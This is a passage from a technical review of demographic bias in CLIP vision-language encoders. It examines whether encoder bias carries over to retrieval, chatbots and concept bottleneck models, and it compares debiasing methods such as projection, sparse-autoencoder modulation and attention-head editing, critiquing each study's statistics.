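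For every portrait, they computed two numbers. The first is an association effect size that compares the portrait's similarity to the 25 most pleasant words with its similarity to the 25 least pleasant. The second is the average pleasantness rating of the words in the 500 retrieved sentences that best matched the portrait. Within each group, they calculated Spearman's rank correlation (ρ) between the two numbers. ρ is 1 if both numbers put the 1,000 portraits in the same order and about 0 if the two orders are unrelated.

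They also searched from text to images, using 864 phrases naming groups and 900 pleasantness-rated photographs of scenes, animals and people. They tested a small CLIP, a large CLIP and Salesforce's image-text model BLIP-2. The table gives the average correlation for each kind of test.

| What the test compares | Images retrieve text | Text retrieves images |
|---|---|---|
| Rated photographs and rated words (baseline) | 0.84 | 0.87 |
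| Portraits and group phrases (baseline) | 0.94 | 0.76 |
| Pleasantness of what portraits or group phrases retrieve | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Groups that rated photographs or words retrieve | 0.91 | 0.78 |

Of the 114 analyses, 42 are baselines, which check whether a pleasant photograph retrieves pleasant words or a picture of a Black woman retrieves phrases for Black women. The other 72 test social bias and average about 0.82, so leaving out the baselines barely changes the average.

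Black women had the least pleasant associations, with a score of −1.43, followed by Black men at −1.31. White men and White women were almost level at 0.44 and 0.45, and Asian women had the most pleasant associations, at 1.21. These are z-scores, which count standard deviations from an average. The average appears to be that of the six groups, because a value of 0.64 for Asian men would give the six scores a mean of zero and a variance of one. If so, the scores show the order of the groups but not how large the original differences were, because they would be the same if all those differences were a hundred times smaller.

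The values also combine tests on portraits with tests on phrases such as "Black Woman", so part of the negative association may come from the words for a group rather than the faces. The study of 131 CLIP models described earlier found that pictures of Black people were closer to pleasant words on average, so the order may not hold for other encoders.

### Two numbers from one list

One objection to the 0.83 is that both quantities come from the same similarities. To search for words that match a portrait, the model computes 20,000 similarities. The effect size uses 50 of them, and the search result depends on which 500 are highest.

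A simple model shows how closely this ties the two numbers together. For one portrait, let r be the correlation, across all 20,000 words, between the words' similarity to the portrait and their pleasantness. If both follow roughly a bell curve, then

average pleasantness of the top 500 ≈ 2.34 × r

in standard deviations above the average word. (The 2.34 is the average height of the top 2.5% of a bell curve.) A portrait with r = 0.1 retrieves words 0.23 standard deviations more pleasant than average, and one with r = −0.1 retrieves words that much less pleasant. The effect size also rises with r. It is in effect an estimate of r from 50 extreme words, while the search result is an estimate from the 500 best matches. A high correlation between them mostly means that the two estimates agree.

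Ghate and colleagues anticipate this objection and reply that the relationship can't be trivial, because the correlation differs between groups. When BLIP-2 retrieved portraits for group phrases, for example, the correlation was 0.86 for Black women and 0.53 for White women. They suggest that captions often mention race for Black women but call White women just "women", so the model has learned a weaker representation of "White women".

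The reply shows that the two numbers aren't identical, but not that they are independent. Two estimates of the same quantity correlate less when the quantity varies less, so a group whose pictures or phrases resemble one another will have a lower correlation for purely statistical reasons. The correlation for White women also isn't low in every test. When BLIP-2 used group phrases to retrieve pleasant or unpleasant photographs, the correlation was 0.86 for White women, 0.53 for Black men and 0.51 for Asian men. A weak representation of "White women" can't easily explain both this high correlation and the low ones in other tests.

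The correlation measures only how well the effect size predicts the search result within a group. Suppose CLIP moved every portrait of a Black woman closer to unpleasant words by the same amount. Both numbers would fall for all 1,000 portraits, but the portraits would stay in nearly the same order, so the correlation would barely change. Measuring how much bias reaches the search results requires comparing the groups' average results.

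The correlation was higher in the larger model, both for portraits of White women and for the baseline with rated photographs and words, which involves no social groups. For the portraits, it was 0.78 in the small CLIP, with about 150 million parameters, and 0.88 in the large one, with about 430 million. For the baseline, it rose from 0.80 to as much as 0.88. Ghate and colleagues conclude that larger models propagate bias more strongly, but perhaps the large CLIP just orders words by pleasantness more consistently, so that 50 of them represent the rest better.

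Two CLIP models are also too few to establish a trend. Across 194 models, Sarridis and colleagues found almost no relation (ρ = 0.05) between size and performance on UrbanCars, a test that places cars among misleading backgrounds and objects. Three models with 83% to 85% accuracy on ImageNet ranged from 31% to 86% on the worst group of UrbanCars pictures. UrbanCars isn't about people, but these results give little reason to expect size alone to predict how a model handles misleading clues.

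The study of retrieval shows that, in zero-shot search, the effect size for a picture is a good guide to the tone of the words the picture will retrieve. As Sarridis and colleagues point out, zero-shot use has no task-specific stage that could correct a bias, so any bias in the scores reaches the user.

### Ten encoders, one language model

The study of retrieval compared pictures or phrases within an encoder. In *From Global to Local*, Ramos, Hirota and colleagues (2025) compared encoders with one another, which is the comparison that matters to someone choosing an encoder. They picked ten models from a published suite of 29 CLIP models, all with similar general accuracy (60 to 65%) but different amounts of bias.

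They connected each encoder to Phi-3, a language model from Microsoft, to make a chatbot that can answer questions about pictures. A small two-layer network converts the image embedding into input for Phi-3. Training changed only this network's weights, while the encoder and Phi-3 stayed frozen. All ten chatbots were trained on the same data, first 558,000 captioned pictures and then collections of questions and answers.

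The researchers measured bias before training by comparing how often the encoder found the right caption for pictures of different groups, and by computing MaxSkew for searches of FairFace. After training, they measured differences between groups in the accuracy of the chatbots' answers and the quality of their captions, and how strongly the answers and captions depended on gender or skin tone. They paired these measures to get the 28 correlations.

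The strongest correlation was 0.61 (p = 0.06), between ethnicity bias in the encoder and skin-tone bias in the chatbot. This is unremarkable, because one or two of the 28 tests would come out this strong by chance even if none of the measures were related. The direction of the gaps didn't reliably carry over either, so a chatbot built on an encoder that did better on pictures of lighter-skinned people didn't consistently do better on them itself.

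However, ten models make a weak test. With ten points, a rank correlation must reach about 0.65 to pass the usual 5% threshold. If the true correlation were 0.5, a study of this size would detect it only about 30% of the time, and it would take about thirty models to detect it 80% of the time. The 28 tests are more informative together, since about eight should have passed if the true correlation were 0.5 for every pair of measures. They all use the same ten encoders, so they could have failed together, but most of the correlations were weak. Strong and general transfer looks unlikely, but moderate transfer for some kinds of bias remains possible.

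A correlation between models also can't detect a bias that all of them share. If all ten encoders linked nurses with women equally strongly, and every chatbot inherited the link in full, there would be no variation to correlate. This is a serious possibility, because the audits suggest that many CLIP models share gendered associations with occupations.

### Why the encoders' differences might disappear

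Ramos and colleagues offer an explanation for the missing correlation. Because the language model is frozen, each connector has to place its images where it can use them. With enough training, all ten connectors should arrive at much the same arrangement, whichever encoder they started from. Any remaining differences in bias would then be mostly noise.

To test this, they listed, for each model, the cosine similarity between every two images in PHASE, a set of annotated web photographs. They then computed the cosine similarity between every two models' lists. The average was 0.940 before the chatbot training and 0.994 afterwards, measured on the output of the connectors. The standard deviation fell from 0.017 to 0.003.

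This fits the explanation but is weaker evidence than it looks, because two lists of positive numbers have a high cosine similarity even if they are unrelated. Suppose that in both models, the similarities between images average 0.5 and vary independently of each other. For large lists, the cosine between them is then

0.5² / (0.5² + σ²)

where σ is the standard deviation within each list. With σ = 0.126 the result is 0.940, and with σ = 0.039 it is 0.994. The same rise could therefore occur because the connectors spread the images more evenly, without any more agreement about which images are alike. Subtracting each list's average first would remove this effect.

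Convergence is still plausible, because the ten connectors share their training data and their language model. But even if the models' similarities match closely over all pairs of images, the models may represent gender or skin tone differently, since these may account for only a small part of the similarities. And if the chatbots did converge, they may have converged on the same bias. Ramos and colleagues' conclusion that the encoder's bias becomes largely irrelevant can therefore hold only for differences in bias between encoders.

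### A ranking that depends on the pictures

According to the same study, correlations between encoders may also be low because an encoder's bias ranking depends heavily on which pictures the auditor uses.

For each of the 29 encoders, Ramos and colleagues sorted the PHASE images into six clusters of similar embeddings. They then looked for sets of at least 100 images that every encoder had clustered together, and found five, each with a recognisable subject. For each set, they ranked the encoders by how much their success at finding the right captions differed between groups, and compared this ranking with the one for all the images.

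| Set of images | Gender: correlation with the overall ranking | Skin tone: correlation with the overall ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Watermarked photographs | 0.59 | 0.56 |
| Sports | −0.01 | −0.08 |
| Music | 0.29 | 0.15 |
| People walking | 0.16 | 0.23 |
| Guitars | −0.12 | Not available |

Only the correlations for watermarked photographs were significant. The encoder with the fourth-lowest gender bias across all the images had the highest gender bias on pictures with guitars.

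Some of this instability must be noise. A set may contain little more than 100 images, and once these are split by gender or skin tone, a few wrong captions can move an encoder several places in the ranking. Whether the cause is noise or a real difference between subjects, an auditor can tell little from an encoder's rank on a mixed collection about its rank on pictures of people playing sports, and presumably the same is true for pictures of people cooking.

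This also makes the chatbot result harder to interpret. The researchers measured bias in the encoders on PHASE, COCO and FairFace, but in the chatbots only on COCO. If the encoders' bias ranking changes from one set of pictures to another, the correlation between encoder bias on one set and chatbot bias on another will be low even where bias does transfer.

### Earlier work on fine-tuning

The doubts about bias transfer began with language models. Steed and colleagues fine-tuned one, RoBERTa, to identify which of 28 occupations a person had, using more than 400,000 online biographies. Before fine-tuning, they measured whether the model assigned a higher probability to "she" or "he" in sentences such as "she is a surgeon". Afterwards, they compared how often it correctly identified each occupation in biographies that used "she" and in those that used "he". In a second task, detecting toxic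 comments, they measured how often the model flagged harmless mentions of groups such as gay people.

Bias before fine-tuning correlated with bias after it, at 0.43 across occupations and 0.59 across groups. But changing the pretrained model had little effect on bias in the finished classifier. Removing gender information from the model's word embeddings reduced bias before fine-tuning, yet the finished classifier was still 1.3 times as likely to recognise a surgeon described as "he" as one described as "she". The pattern of bias across occupations also stayed mostly the same when the researchers added random noise to the embeddings or skipped pretraining altogether.

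Steed and colleagues explain the correlation by a common cause. The web text used for pretraining and the biographies used for fine-tuning come from the same culture, so both associate surgeons with men. They checked this with a regression of the form

log(recognition rate for "she" / recognition rate for "he") = β₀ + β₁ × (bias before fine-tuning) + β₂ × (share of "she" biographies in the occupation) + controls

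A 10% increase in the share of "she" biographies was associated with a 6.5% increase in the ratio. Lowering the earlier bias by 0.3, about as much as the mitigation had achieved for nurses, was associated with only a 0.5% change in the ratio.

Balancing the fine-tuning data didn't work either. With equal numbers of "she" and "he" biographies in each occupation, the pattern of bias was almost the same as before (a correlation of 0.94). On the toxicity task, deleting every mention of a group from the training comments helped only if the model had no pretraining. The pretrained model still classified the single word "gay" as toxic, presumably because of how people use it on the web. Pretraining therefore affected bias in a way that the regression had not shown.

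Some early evidence was positive. *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2020) reports that mitigation can survive later fine-tuning. The researchers trained a language model to be less biased on one task, replaced its last layer, and fine-tuned it on another task with no further mitigation. Training the model this way changes more of it than removing a direction from its word embeddings does, which may be why more of the effect lasted.

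In *Evaluating Bias and Fairness in Gender-Neutral Pretrained Vision-and-Language Models*, Cabello, Bugliarello and colleagues (2023) studied this question in models that combine images and text. They further pretrained three families of models, LXMERT, ALBEF and BLIP, on captions with gendered words replaced by neutral ones, so that "a woman walking her dog" became "a person walking their dog". They then fine-tuned the models to answer questions about pictures and to match pictures with text.

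Cabello and colleagues conclude that bias amplification before fine-tuning is independent of bias amplification after it. After the extra training, amplification went down in some fine-tuned models and up in others. However, the extra training may not have reduced bias in the pretrained models. By the amplification measure, the original LXMERT showed slightly less gender bias than its data, and the extra training brought it level with the data. The training had some benefit, since differences in accuracy between pictures of women, men and people of unstated gender shrank in most models on one set of questions and on retrieval. Most of these results come from single training runs, and Cabello and colleagues warn that the measures fluctuate between runs.

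### When pretrained bias survives

Wang and Russakovsky (2023), in *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*, asked when a pretrained bias matters. They trained one image network to recognise gender in CelebA and three others to recognise attributes such as hats. They then fine-tuned each network to recognise 11 further attributes, using 1,024 pictures. Starting from the gender network increased the gap in false positives between women and men for four attributes (earrings, brown hair, blond hair and bags under the eyes) and made no difference for the other seven.

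The pretrained bias mattered more when an attribute was strongly correlated with gender in the fine-tuning data, when it was hard to see compared with gender, and when there were few pictures. The choice of starting network stopped mattering at around 512 pictures for earrings and about 4,096 for bags under the eyes, which are harder to see.

Small changes to the data could correct much of the bias. In one test, women made up 20% of the people with bags under their eyes in the fine-tuning data, and the gap in false positives was 46 percentage points. Raising women's share to 30% cut the gap to 27 points with no loss of accuracy (AUC 0.88). At 40%, the gap was 5 points and the AUC 0.85. Reweighting the existing pictures helped less, cutting the gap from 45 points to 34 at the 30% level and to 17 at 40%.

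These results depend on retraining every layer. Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022) compared this with retraining only the last layer in *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?* They added a yellow square to some of the dog pictures in ImageNet, so that the network learned to associate the square with dogs, and then adapted the network to other tasks. Adding the square to a picture still caused mistakes, and caused more when only the last layer had been retrained. They then put the square on pictures of every class in the new training data, so that it no longer helped to identify the class. Retraining every layer on this data removed the bias, but retraining only the last layer did not fully remove it.

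A second experiment is closer to social bias. Salman and colleagues trained a network to tell old faces from young ones on CelebA pictures in which the men were mostly old and the women mostly young. They then froze the network and trained a new last layer on equal numbers of old and young men and women. The resulting model still tended to classify men as old and women as young.

They also give a mathematical reason why a small dataset may leave a bias in place. In a linear classifier with weights w, training on a picture with features x and label y changes the weights in proportion to

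(σ(w · x) − y) x

where σ converts the score to a probability. Every change is a multiple of some training picture's features. If a biased direction v is perpendicular to all the training pictures, then w · v never changes, however long the training runs. With 512 features and 100 pictures, at least 412 independent directions keep their pretrained weights.

A frozen network doesn't always preserve a bias, though. Wang and Russakovsky cite work by Kirichenko and colleagues in which retraining only the last layer was enough to overcome a misleading clue. Kirichenko and colleagues had about 130,000 pictures from CelebA.

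### Where concept bottleneck models fall

The studies largely agree when compared by how much of the pretrained representation the final decision still uses. Zero-shot retrieval uses CLIP's scores as they are, so a bias in the scores appears in the results almost by definition. The chatbots keep the encoder frozen but use hundreds of thousands of examples to train a connector that adapts its output to a language model. Retraining a whole network can change even the features. A possible explanation for the studies' different results is that as a system relearns more, its bias depends more on the new data and less on the choice of encoder. No single experiment has tested this by varying the amount of relearning while holding the encoders, the task and the measure of bias fixed.

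A concept bottleneck model (CBM) probably falls between zero-shot retrieval and the chatbots, but none of these studies tested one.

A shift in CLIP's scores is likely to reach the classifier head, because the model either uses CLIP's similarities directly as concept scores or trains a layer to imitate them. Hall and colleagues found that Detic and LSeg often had gaps in the same direction as CLIP, which suggests that bias can also survive in systems that reuse only parts of CLIP.

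Training can change only the head, whose weights can sometimes cancel the shifts, which a zero-shot classifier can't do. But the head is a single linear layer with a penalty on its weights, so it can't rearrange the scores as freely as a two-layer connector can. The nearest experiment is therefore the frozen network with a new last layer, where bias remained after training on balanced data. In the CBM's favour, its head doesn't start from pretrained weights, and the penalty pushes weights towards zero unless they help fit the training pictures, so the argument about untouched directions doesn't apply to it.

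The size of the dataset suggests the opposite. The activity classifier of Tong and colleagues had about 104 pictures per activity, and many activities were unbalanced by gender. Wang and Russakovsky found that bias from pretraining matters most under these conditions. A CBM trained on 100,000 balanced pictures might depend much less on its encoder.

The CBM's design should matter too. Zero-shot variants have no trained head, so an audit of the encoder's scores should apply to them fairly directly, as it does to retrieval. In models like KnoBo, whose concept detectors learn from separate labels, bias depends more on those labels. For a CBM with CLIP's scores and a trained head, an audit can identify concepts whose scores need checking, but it can't predict how biased the decisions will be. The imSitu comparison can't show how encoder bias relates to decision bias, because all its classifiers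 used the same encoder.

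## Removing bias from the encoder before concepts are scored

Tong and colleagues reduced bias by filtering the concept scores and training the head against an adversary, but they left CLIP unchanged. Another option is to edit the embeddings. Every concept score is the product of an image embedding and a text embedding, so editing them can change every score at once, including those of concepts nobody has audited.

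### Projecting out a gender direction

Chuang, Jampani and colleagues (2023), in *Debiasing Vision-Language Models via Biased Prompts*, used text prompts to find the part of an embedding to remove. Their method needs no labelled pictures. One embeds prompts such as "a photo of a male" and "a photo of a female", puts the results in the columns of a matrix A, and computes

P = I − A(AᵀA)⁻¹Aᵀ

Multiplying a text embedding t by P removes the part of t that lies along those prompts. With a single direction a, this is

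P t = t − [(t · a) / (a · a)] a

Suppose that embeddings have only two dimensions, the first for gender and the second for signs of nursing, so the gender direction is a = (1, 0). Let the text embedding of "nurse" be (0.28, 0.96), and let the embeddings of pictures of a female nurse and a male nurse be (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.6, 0.8). The woman's picture scores 0.168 + 0.768 = 0.936 and the man's scores −0.168 + 0.768 = 0.6. Projecting out a changes "nurse" to (0, 0.96), and both pictures then score 0.768, or 0.8 once the text vector is rescaled to length one.

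Real prompts don't isolate gender this neatly. "A photo of a male" also describes a photograph of a person, so projection removes that content too. Chuang and colleagues found cosines of 0.77 to 0.85 between prompts for hair colour and gendered prompts. If an embedding has a cosine of 0.83 with the male prompt, projection removes at least 0.83², or 69%, of its squared length. Projecting out only the difference between the male and female prompts would remove far less. If those two prompts had a cosine of 0.9 with each other, an embedding with cosines of 0.83 and 0.78 to them would lose about 1% of its squared length.

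Chuang and colleagues added a calibration step because plain projection was unreliable. It uses pairs of prompts that differ only in gender, such as "a photo of a male doctor" and "a photo of a female doctor", and looks for a matrix that stays close to P while bringing the two embeddings in each pair, zᵢ and zⱼ, together:

minimise ‖P′ − P‖² + (λ/|S|) Σ ‖P′zᵢ − P′zⱼ‖²

Here S is the set of pairs and λ sets their weight. The solution has an exact formula, so the method still requires no training. The table shows zero-shot results for hair colour in CelebA with a ViT-L/14 encoder.

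| Version | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 87.6% | 72.8% |
| Projection | 87.0% | 71.1% |
| Calibrated projection | 86.2% | 76.1% |

Plain projection made the worst group slightly worse. Calibration improved it by 3.3 points and cost 1.4 points of average accuracy.

Projection can also increase bias on other tests. *SANER* (2024) found that projection raised racial skew in FairFace searches for occupations from 57.4 to 75.3 (skew multiplied by 100). The paper's own method, which trains an extra module without attribute labels, lowered the skew to 45.7.

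### Removing several directions

An embedding's gender information doesn't all lie in one direction, so Zhao and colleagues remove several. They train a linear classifier on gender-labeled pictures to predict gender from image embeddings, project out the direction it relies on, train a new classifier on what remains, and repeat. Finally, they add the same neutral vector back to every embedding, which keeps the embeddings closer to the ones CLIP normally produces without reintroducing gender differences.

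They call the method Subspace Projection Debiasing (SPD) and compare it with SFID, an earlier method that edits individual coordinates. SFID picks the 100 coordinates, out of 512, that best predict gender and replaces them with neutral values. The table gives results for CLIP ViT-B/32, with SPD removing five directions. The second column shows how often a newly trained linear classifier still predicts gender correctly from the edited FairFace embeddings.

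| Version | Gender guessed correctly, FairFace | Accuracy, FACET | ΔDP, FACET |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 94.7% | 52.17% | 11.60 |
| SFID | 94.0% | 52.14% | 10.15 |
| SPD | 67.7% | 51.29% | 9.94 |

SFID left almost all of the gender information in place and still reduced ΔDP nearly as much as SPD did. Their ΔDP values differ by 0.21, much less than the standard deviation of either result, about 0.8. As explained earlier, these values can't follow the formula printed in the paper, so only comparisons within the table are meaningful. The trained head of a concept bottleneck model can learn to use leftover gender information, but a zero-shot classifier can't, because its text embeddings are fixed. The second column is therefore more relevant to a concept bottleneck model than ΔDP is.

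Zhao and colleagues also argue that single coordinates are the wrong target because each one encodes several attributes. Of the 100 coordinates most useful for predicting race, 37 were also among the top 100 for gender and 20 among the top 100 for age. Chance alone would produce an overlap of about 100²/512 ≈ 20, so the overlap between race and age doesn't support their argument. The gender information that remains after SFID is better evidence against targeting single coordinates.

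Deleting coordinates outright can do more damage. The supplement to *Target Bias Is All You Need* reports a test of one such method, CLIP-clip, on photographs of birds with misleading backgrounds. With a ViT-L/14 encoder, CLIP-clip lowered average accuracy from 91% to 71% and worst-group accuracy from 45% to 16%.

### Damping features found by a sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder represents an embedding as a combination of a few features chosen from a large set, then rebuilds the embedding from them. If one feature stands for "female" and another for "medicine", it should be possible to reduce the first without changing the second. *SEM* (Guimard, Bartsch and colleagues, 2026) trained one with 16,384 features on the CLIP embeddings of 8.5 million captions. Its method, Sparse Embedding Modulation, edits only text embeddings and needs no labelled pictures.

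For each feature, SEM computes two numbers between 0 and 1. The content score C is the share of a set of neutral prompts on which the feature is less active than on the phrase being edited. The bias score B is high if the feature is much more active on prompts for one group, such as women, than on neutral prompts and prompts for other groups. The feature's activity h then becomes

h′ = M h + (1 − M) m, with M = (1 + C − B)²

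where m is the feature's median activity on the neutral prompts. With C = 0.6 and B = 0.95, M is about 0.42, so the new value is 42% of the old one plus 58% of the neutral one.

This formula seems to work poorly when the stereotype is strong. If "nurse" activates the "female" feature more strongly than 98% of the neutral prompts do, C is 0.98. With B = 0.95, M is then about 1.06, so SEM slightly strengthens the feature it should dampen. One variant computes C from paraphrases of the phrase, which helps only if the paraphrases are less gendered than the original.

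The table shows MaxSkew@500 for searches of FairFace with stereotype phrases such as "a photo of a criminal". Both methods received only prompts naming the groups.

| Encoder | Attribute | Original CLIP | Projection | SEM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | Gender | 0.346 | 0.521 | 0.277 |
| ViT-B/16 | Race | 0.795 | 0.818 | 0.749 |
| ViT-L/14 | Gender | 0.326 | 0.164 | 0.298 |
| ViT-L/14 | Race | 0.798 | 0.783 | 0.706 |

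SEM's gains are modest but consistent. Projection halved gender skew in the larger encoder but made it much worse in the smaller one, so it needs to be tested on each encoder it is used with. BendVLM, which also uses labelled pictures while the system is running, had far lower gender skews than either method, at 0.105 and 0.080.

Guimard and colleagues also tested how much of a profession's meaning survives. They edited prompts such as "a photo of a female doctor" and compared the results with the original embedding of "a photo of a doctor". The average cosine was 0.878 after SEM and 0.415 after projection. The low value for projection would make sense if it removes the part that all photographs of people share. However, the test favours SEM because the researchers computed C from the neutral prompt "doctor", which gave SEM the information that "female" wasn't part of the content. No such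 reference is available for "nurse" if CLIP's embedding of the neutral prompt already encodes "female".

### Correcting images and text together

All the text-only methods leave the image embeddings as they were. For a projection, this matters less than it seems. P is symmetric, and applying it twice is the same as applying it once, so for an image embedding v

v · (P t) = (P v) · t = (P v) · (P t)

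Before any rescaling, editing the text alone gives the same score as editing both the text and the image. The edit can miss a difference between pictures of women and men that doesn't lie along the directions found from text. In the two-dimensional example, suppose CLIP places the man's picture at (−0.8, 0.6) instead, a little lower on the nursing axis, although his uniform is just as visible. After the projection, the woman scores 0.8 and the man 0.6, and the remaining gap comes entirely from the image encoder.

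Zhang and colleagues found some evidence that CLIP's image and text embeddings have different biases, and designed a correction for both. They add a small network after the frozen encoders to estimate the biased part of each embedding, then subtract that part. Training makes the estimates for a matching picture and caption similar. It also makes prompts that differ only in gender behave alike while still matching the right pictures. The training requires faces labelled for the attribute being corrected.

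The table shows gender skew (MaxSkew) for a ViT-B/16 encoder, with ImageNet accuracy as a check on general ability. The two trained or fitted methods used FairFace labels, and the projection used only prompts.

| Version | Skew, FairFace | Skew, FACET | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 0.218 | 0.478 | 68.31% |
| CLIP-clip (deleted coordinates) | 0.103 | 0.478 | 68.00% |
| Calibrated projection | 0.161 | 0.460 | 65.07% |
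| Joint correction | 0.080 | 0.446 | 68.05% |
| Joint correction without matching the two biases | 0.095 | 0.436 | 67.84% |

The joint correction did best on cropped faces and lowered accuracy only slightly. On FACET's full-body photographs, which are closer to an activity classifier's usual input, it removed only 7% of the skew, though some of that skew may come from correct retrieval. The last row also weakens the argument for matching the two biases, since without that step gender skew on FACET was slightly lower and the other two results were only slightly worse. The step mattered more for race, where FairFace skew fell from 0.528 to 0.353 with it and only to 0.492 without it.

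*A Closed-Form Solution for Debiasing Vision-Language Models with Utility Guarantees* (2026) agrees that image and text embeddings encode biases jointly, but found no systematic advantage in training an extra network to remove them. Guimard and colleagues consider text-only methods about as effective as image-based ones. Their evidence comes mostly from retrieval and zero-shot classification, where text embeddings alone serve as the classifier's weights.

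### Editing attention heads

Edits can also be made earlier, inside the image encoder. *Locating Demographic Bias at the Attention-Head Level in CLIP's Vision Encoder* slightly reduced gender bias on FACET without lowering accuracy, using FACET's labels to tune which attention heads to edit. The researchers present the edit as a diagnostic tool and advise against using it as a fix, because it partly redistributes errors. Accuracy rose in 11 of the 19 occupations with significant gender disparities and fell in 7.

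Yeo, Mao and colleagues (2025) propose a fix called Locate-Then-Correct in *Debiasing CLIP*. They take pictures that go against the stereotype and compare the attention heads' contributions in the pictures CLIP misclassifies with those in the pictures it classifies correctly. If a head stands out in the misclassified pictures, they replace its output with an average. They boost the heads that stand out in the correctly classified pictures along directions that separate the correct class from its rival, such as the difference between two text descriptions.

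The method needs gender labels for a validation set, but CLIP's own gender predictions, which were 99% accurate, worked equally well. The test used GenderBias-VL, a set of artificial pictures showing each occupation with both genders. The table gives the average gap in accuracy between women and men, in percentage points.

| Encoder | Occupations | Original CLIP | Calibrated projection | Locate-Then-Correct |
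|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | All tested | 16.3 | 10.2 | 9.4 |
| ViT-B/16 | Ten most biased | 74.0 | 36.2 | 10.0 |
| ViT-L/14 | All tested | 12.9 | 9.2 | 9.8 |
| ViT-L/14 | Ten most biased | 54.7 | 29.7 | 18.0 |
| ViT-H/14 | All tested | 15.2 | 9.4 | 10.1 |
| ViT-H/14 | Ten most biased | 67.7 | 32.5 | 27.4 |

Editing heads helped most with the ten worst occupations. Across all occupations, simple projection was slightly better in two of the three encoders. The ten were chosen because they had the worst results with the original model, so some of their improvement would probably occur with any change to the model. A gap can also shrink because accuracy falls for the group that had been doing better. On the bird photographs, though, average accuracy with ViT-B/16 rose from 72.1% to 74.6%, while worst-group accuracy rose from 49.7% to 73.3%.

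Only the step that replaces outputs with averages would transfer to concept scores. The boost requires a correct class and a rival class, and a list of concepts like "a stove" and "a kettle" has neither. When Yeo and colleagues used the averaging step alone on FairFace, gender skew fell from 31.3 to 16.8 in the smallest encoder, but only from 30.1 to 26.2 and from 13.3 to 12.0 in the larger ones.

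*Debiasing CLIP with Neural Interventions*, presented in 2026, uses labelled inputs to find which attention heads to change, then either sets their outputs to zero or replaces those outputs with a prototype for a demographic group. It reports less gender and ethnicity bias in search and zero-shot classification without a loss in performance.

### What else the edits change

Some concepts, such as "pregnant", depend on gender. In the two-dimensional example, let the second axis stand for a large belly and let "pregnant" be (0.8, 0.6). A pregnant woman at (0.6, 0.8) scores 0.96, and a man with a large belly at (−0.6, 0.8) scores 0. After projection and rescaling, "pregnant" is (0, 1) and both score 0.8. The projection that corrected "nurse" makes "pregnant" inaccurate because it removes the gender component whether that component reflects a stereotype or a fact about bodies. Exempting such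 concepts would keep them accurate, but the head could then use their scores to infer gender.

This damage can be severe in image generators. Zhao and colleagues asked Stable Diffusion XL for pictures of a man or a woman in a given occupation. The original model produced the wrong gender in 2.4% of cases. The error rate rose to 44.6% with DeAR, an older method that trains a correction to the embeddings, and to 42.5% with learned debiasing prompts. SPD avoided the damage, with an error rate of 0.8%.

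Removing one attribute can also remove another. After Zhao and colleagues projected out ten directions for age, a linear classifier could guess gender for only 55.5% of the faces, compared with 59.3% after they projected out ten directions for gender. With only five age directions removed, it could still guess gender for 94.0%. Projecting out many directions therefore erases much more than the target attribute, and some of what is lost may be useful for recognising ordinary concepts. In the FACET audit, the searches for gender and age found one attention head in common. Neutralising it reduced gender bias but raised age bias among guards from 0.238 to 0.252.

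Gerych, Parent and colleagues (2026), in *Wring Out the Bias*, give a mathematical reason why projection may increase biases that nobody is watching. Let v be an embedding and Pᶜv the part of it that the projection removes. For any concept at right angles to the removed directions, such as race in the ideal case, the bias becomes

new bias = old bias × ‖v‖ / ‖v − Pᶜv‖

where bias means the difference between v's cosines with two groups. The fraction is greater than 1 whenever the projection removes anything. If v has length 1 and loses a component of length 0.6, the remaining length is 0.8, and a racial difference of 0.04 becomes 0.05.

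The formula is correct, but it overstates the problem for some uses. If v is a search phrase, every picture's score grows by the same factor, so the order of the results stays the same. Removing gender from the scores can still change the order, because any racial component then has more influence on which pictures come first.

WRING, an alternative to projection, rotates the embedding instead of shortening it. It replaces the part that projection would remove with a vector of the same length that is equally similar to every group. This leaves biases at right angles unchanged. It may also avoid the other problem with projection, because a vector equally similar to "male" and "female" retains some of what the two prompts have in common.

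### A debiased encoder under a concept bottleneck model

No published study appears to have built a concept bottleneck model on a debiased encoder and measured the bias of its decisions. The algebra does show which edits to the encoder could keep gender information from reaching the classifier head, and these edits differ more than their image-search results suggest.

In a model that feeds CLIP's similarities directly to the head, the scores are s = T x, where x is the image embedding and the rows of T are the concepts' text embeddings. Applying the same projection P to every concept gives

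s = T P x

The head now receives only P x, so no weights it learns can recover the part of the image embedding that P removed, even with thousands of concepts. This is true even though the edit changed only text. Rescaling each concept afterwards makes no important difference, particularly if the model standardises its scores.

SEM gives no such guarantee, because it edits each concept differently. The scores become s = T′x, and if the new matrix T′ still has full column rank, the head can in principle reconstruct all of x, including gender. In the earlier example with three concepts, subtracting one score from another left 0.3g, where g stands for gender. If an edit made every shift ten times smaller, an audit of single concepts would show a large improvement, but the subtraction would still leave 0.03g, which identifies gender perfectly. The head would need weights ten times as large to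 use it, so the penalty on weights would make this less likely but not impossible.

Projection removes only the information that lies along its chosen directions. Zhao and colleagues learned theirs from cropped faces, and after they removed five, gender could still be guessed correctly for two faces in three. Gender cues in full-body photographs, such as clothing, may lie along other directions. Even a projection that defeats every linear classifier can leave non-linear traces of gender. For example, if women's embeddings lie at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) and men's at (1, −1) and (−1, 1), no straight line separates them with more than 75% accuracy, and a classifier based on the group averages can't tell them apart. But the product of the two coordinates is 1 for every woman and −1 for every man. A plain linear head can't multiply its inputs, but adding a ReLU to the concept layer, as Tapli and colleagues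 did, or a top-k filter could make some of these traces usable.

The effect of debiasing also depends on how the model obtains its scores. In a label-free model, debiased scores would give the concept layer better targets to imitate, but the separate image network beneath it still contains gender information, which can enter the layer's scores where the imitation is inaccurate. In the hybrid post-hoc model, the edit would have to be applied to the embedding that the second predictor uses, since editing only the concepts' text would leave gender information available to that predictor.

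Editing the encoder also can't balance the training labels or stop correctly scored proxy concepts, such as neckties, from being associated with one gender. When Wang and colleagues blacked out the people in COCO pictures, bias amplification remained, which suggests that a concept bottleneck model could stay noticeably biased even if its scores didn't depend on the person at all.
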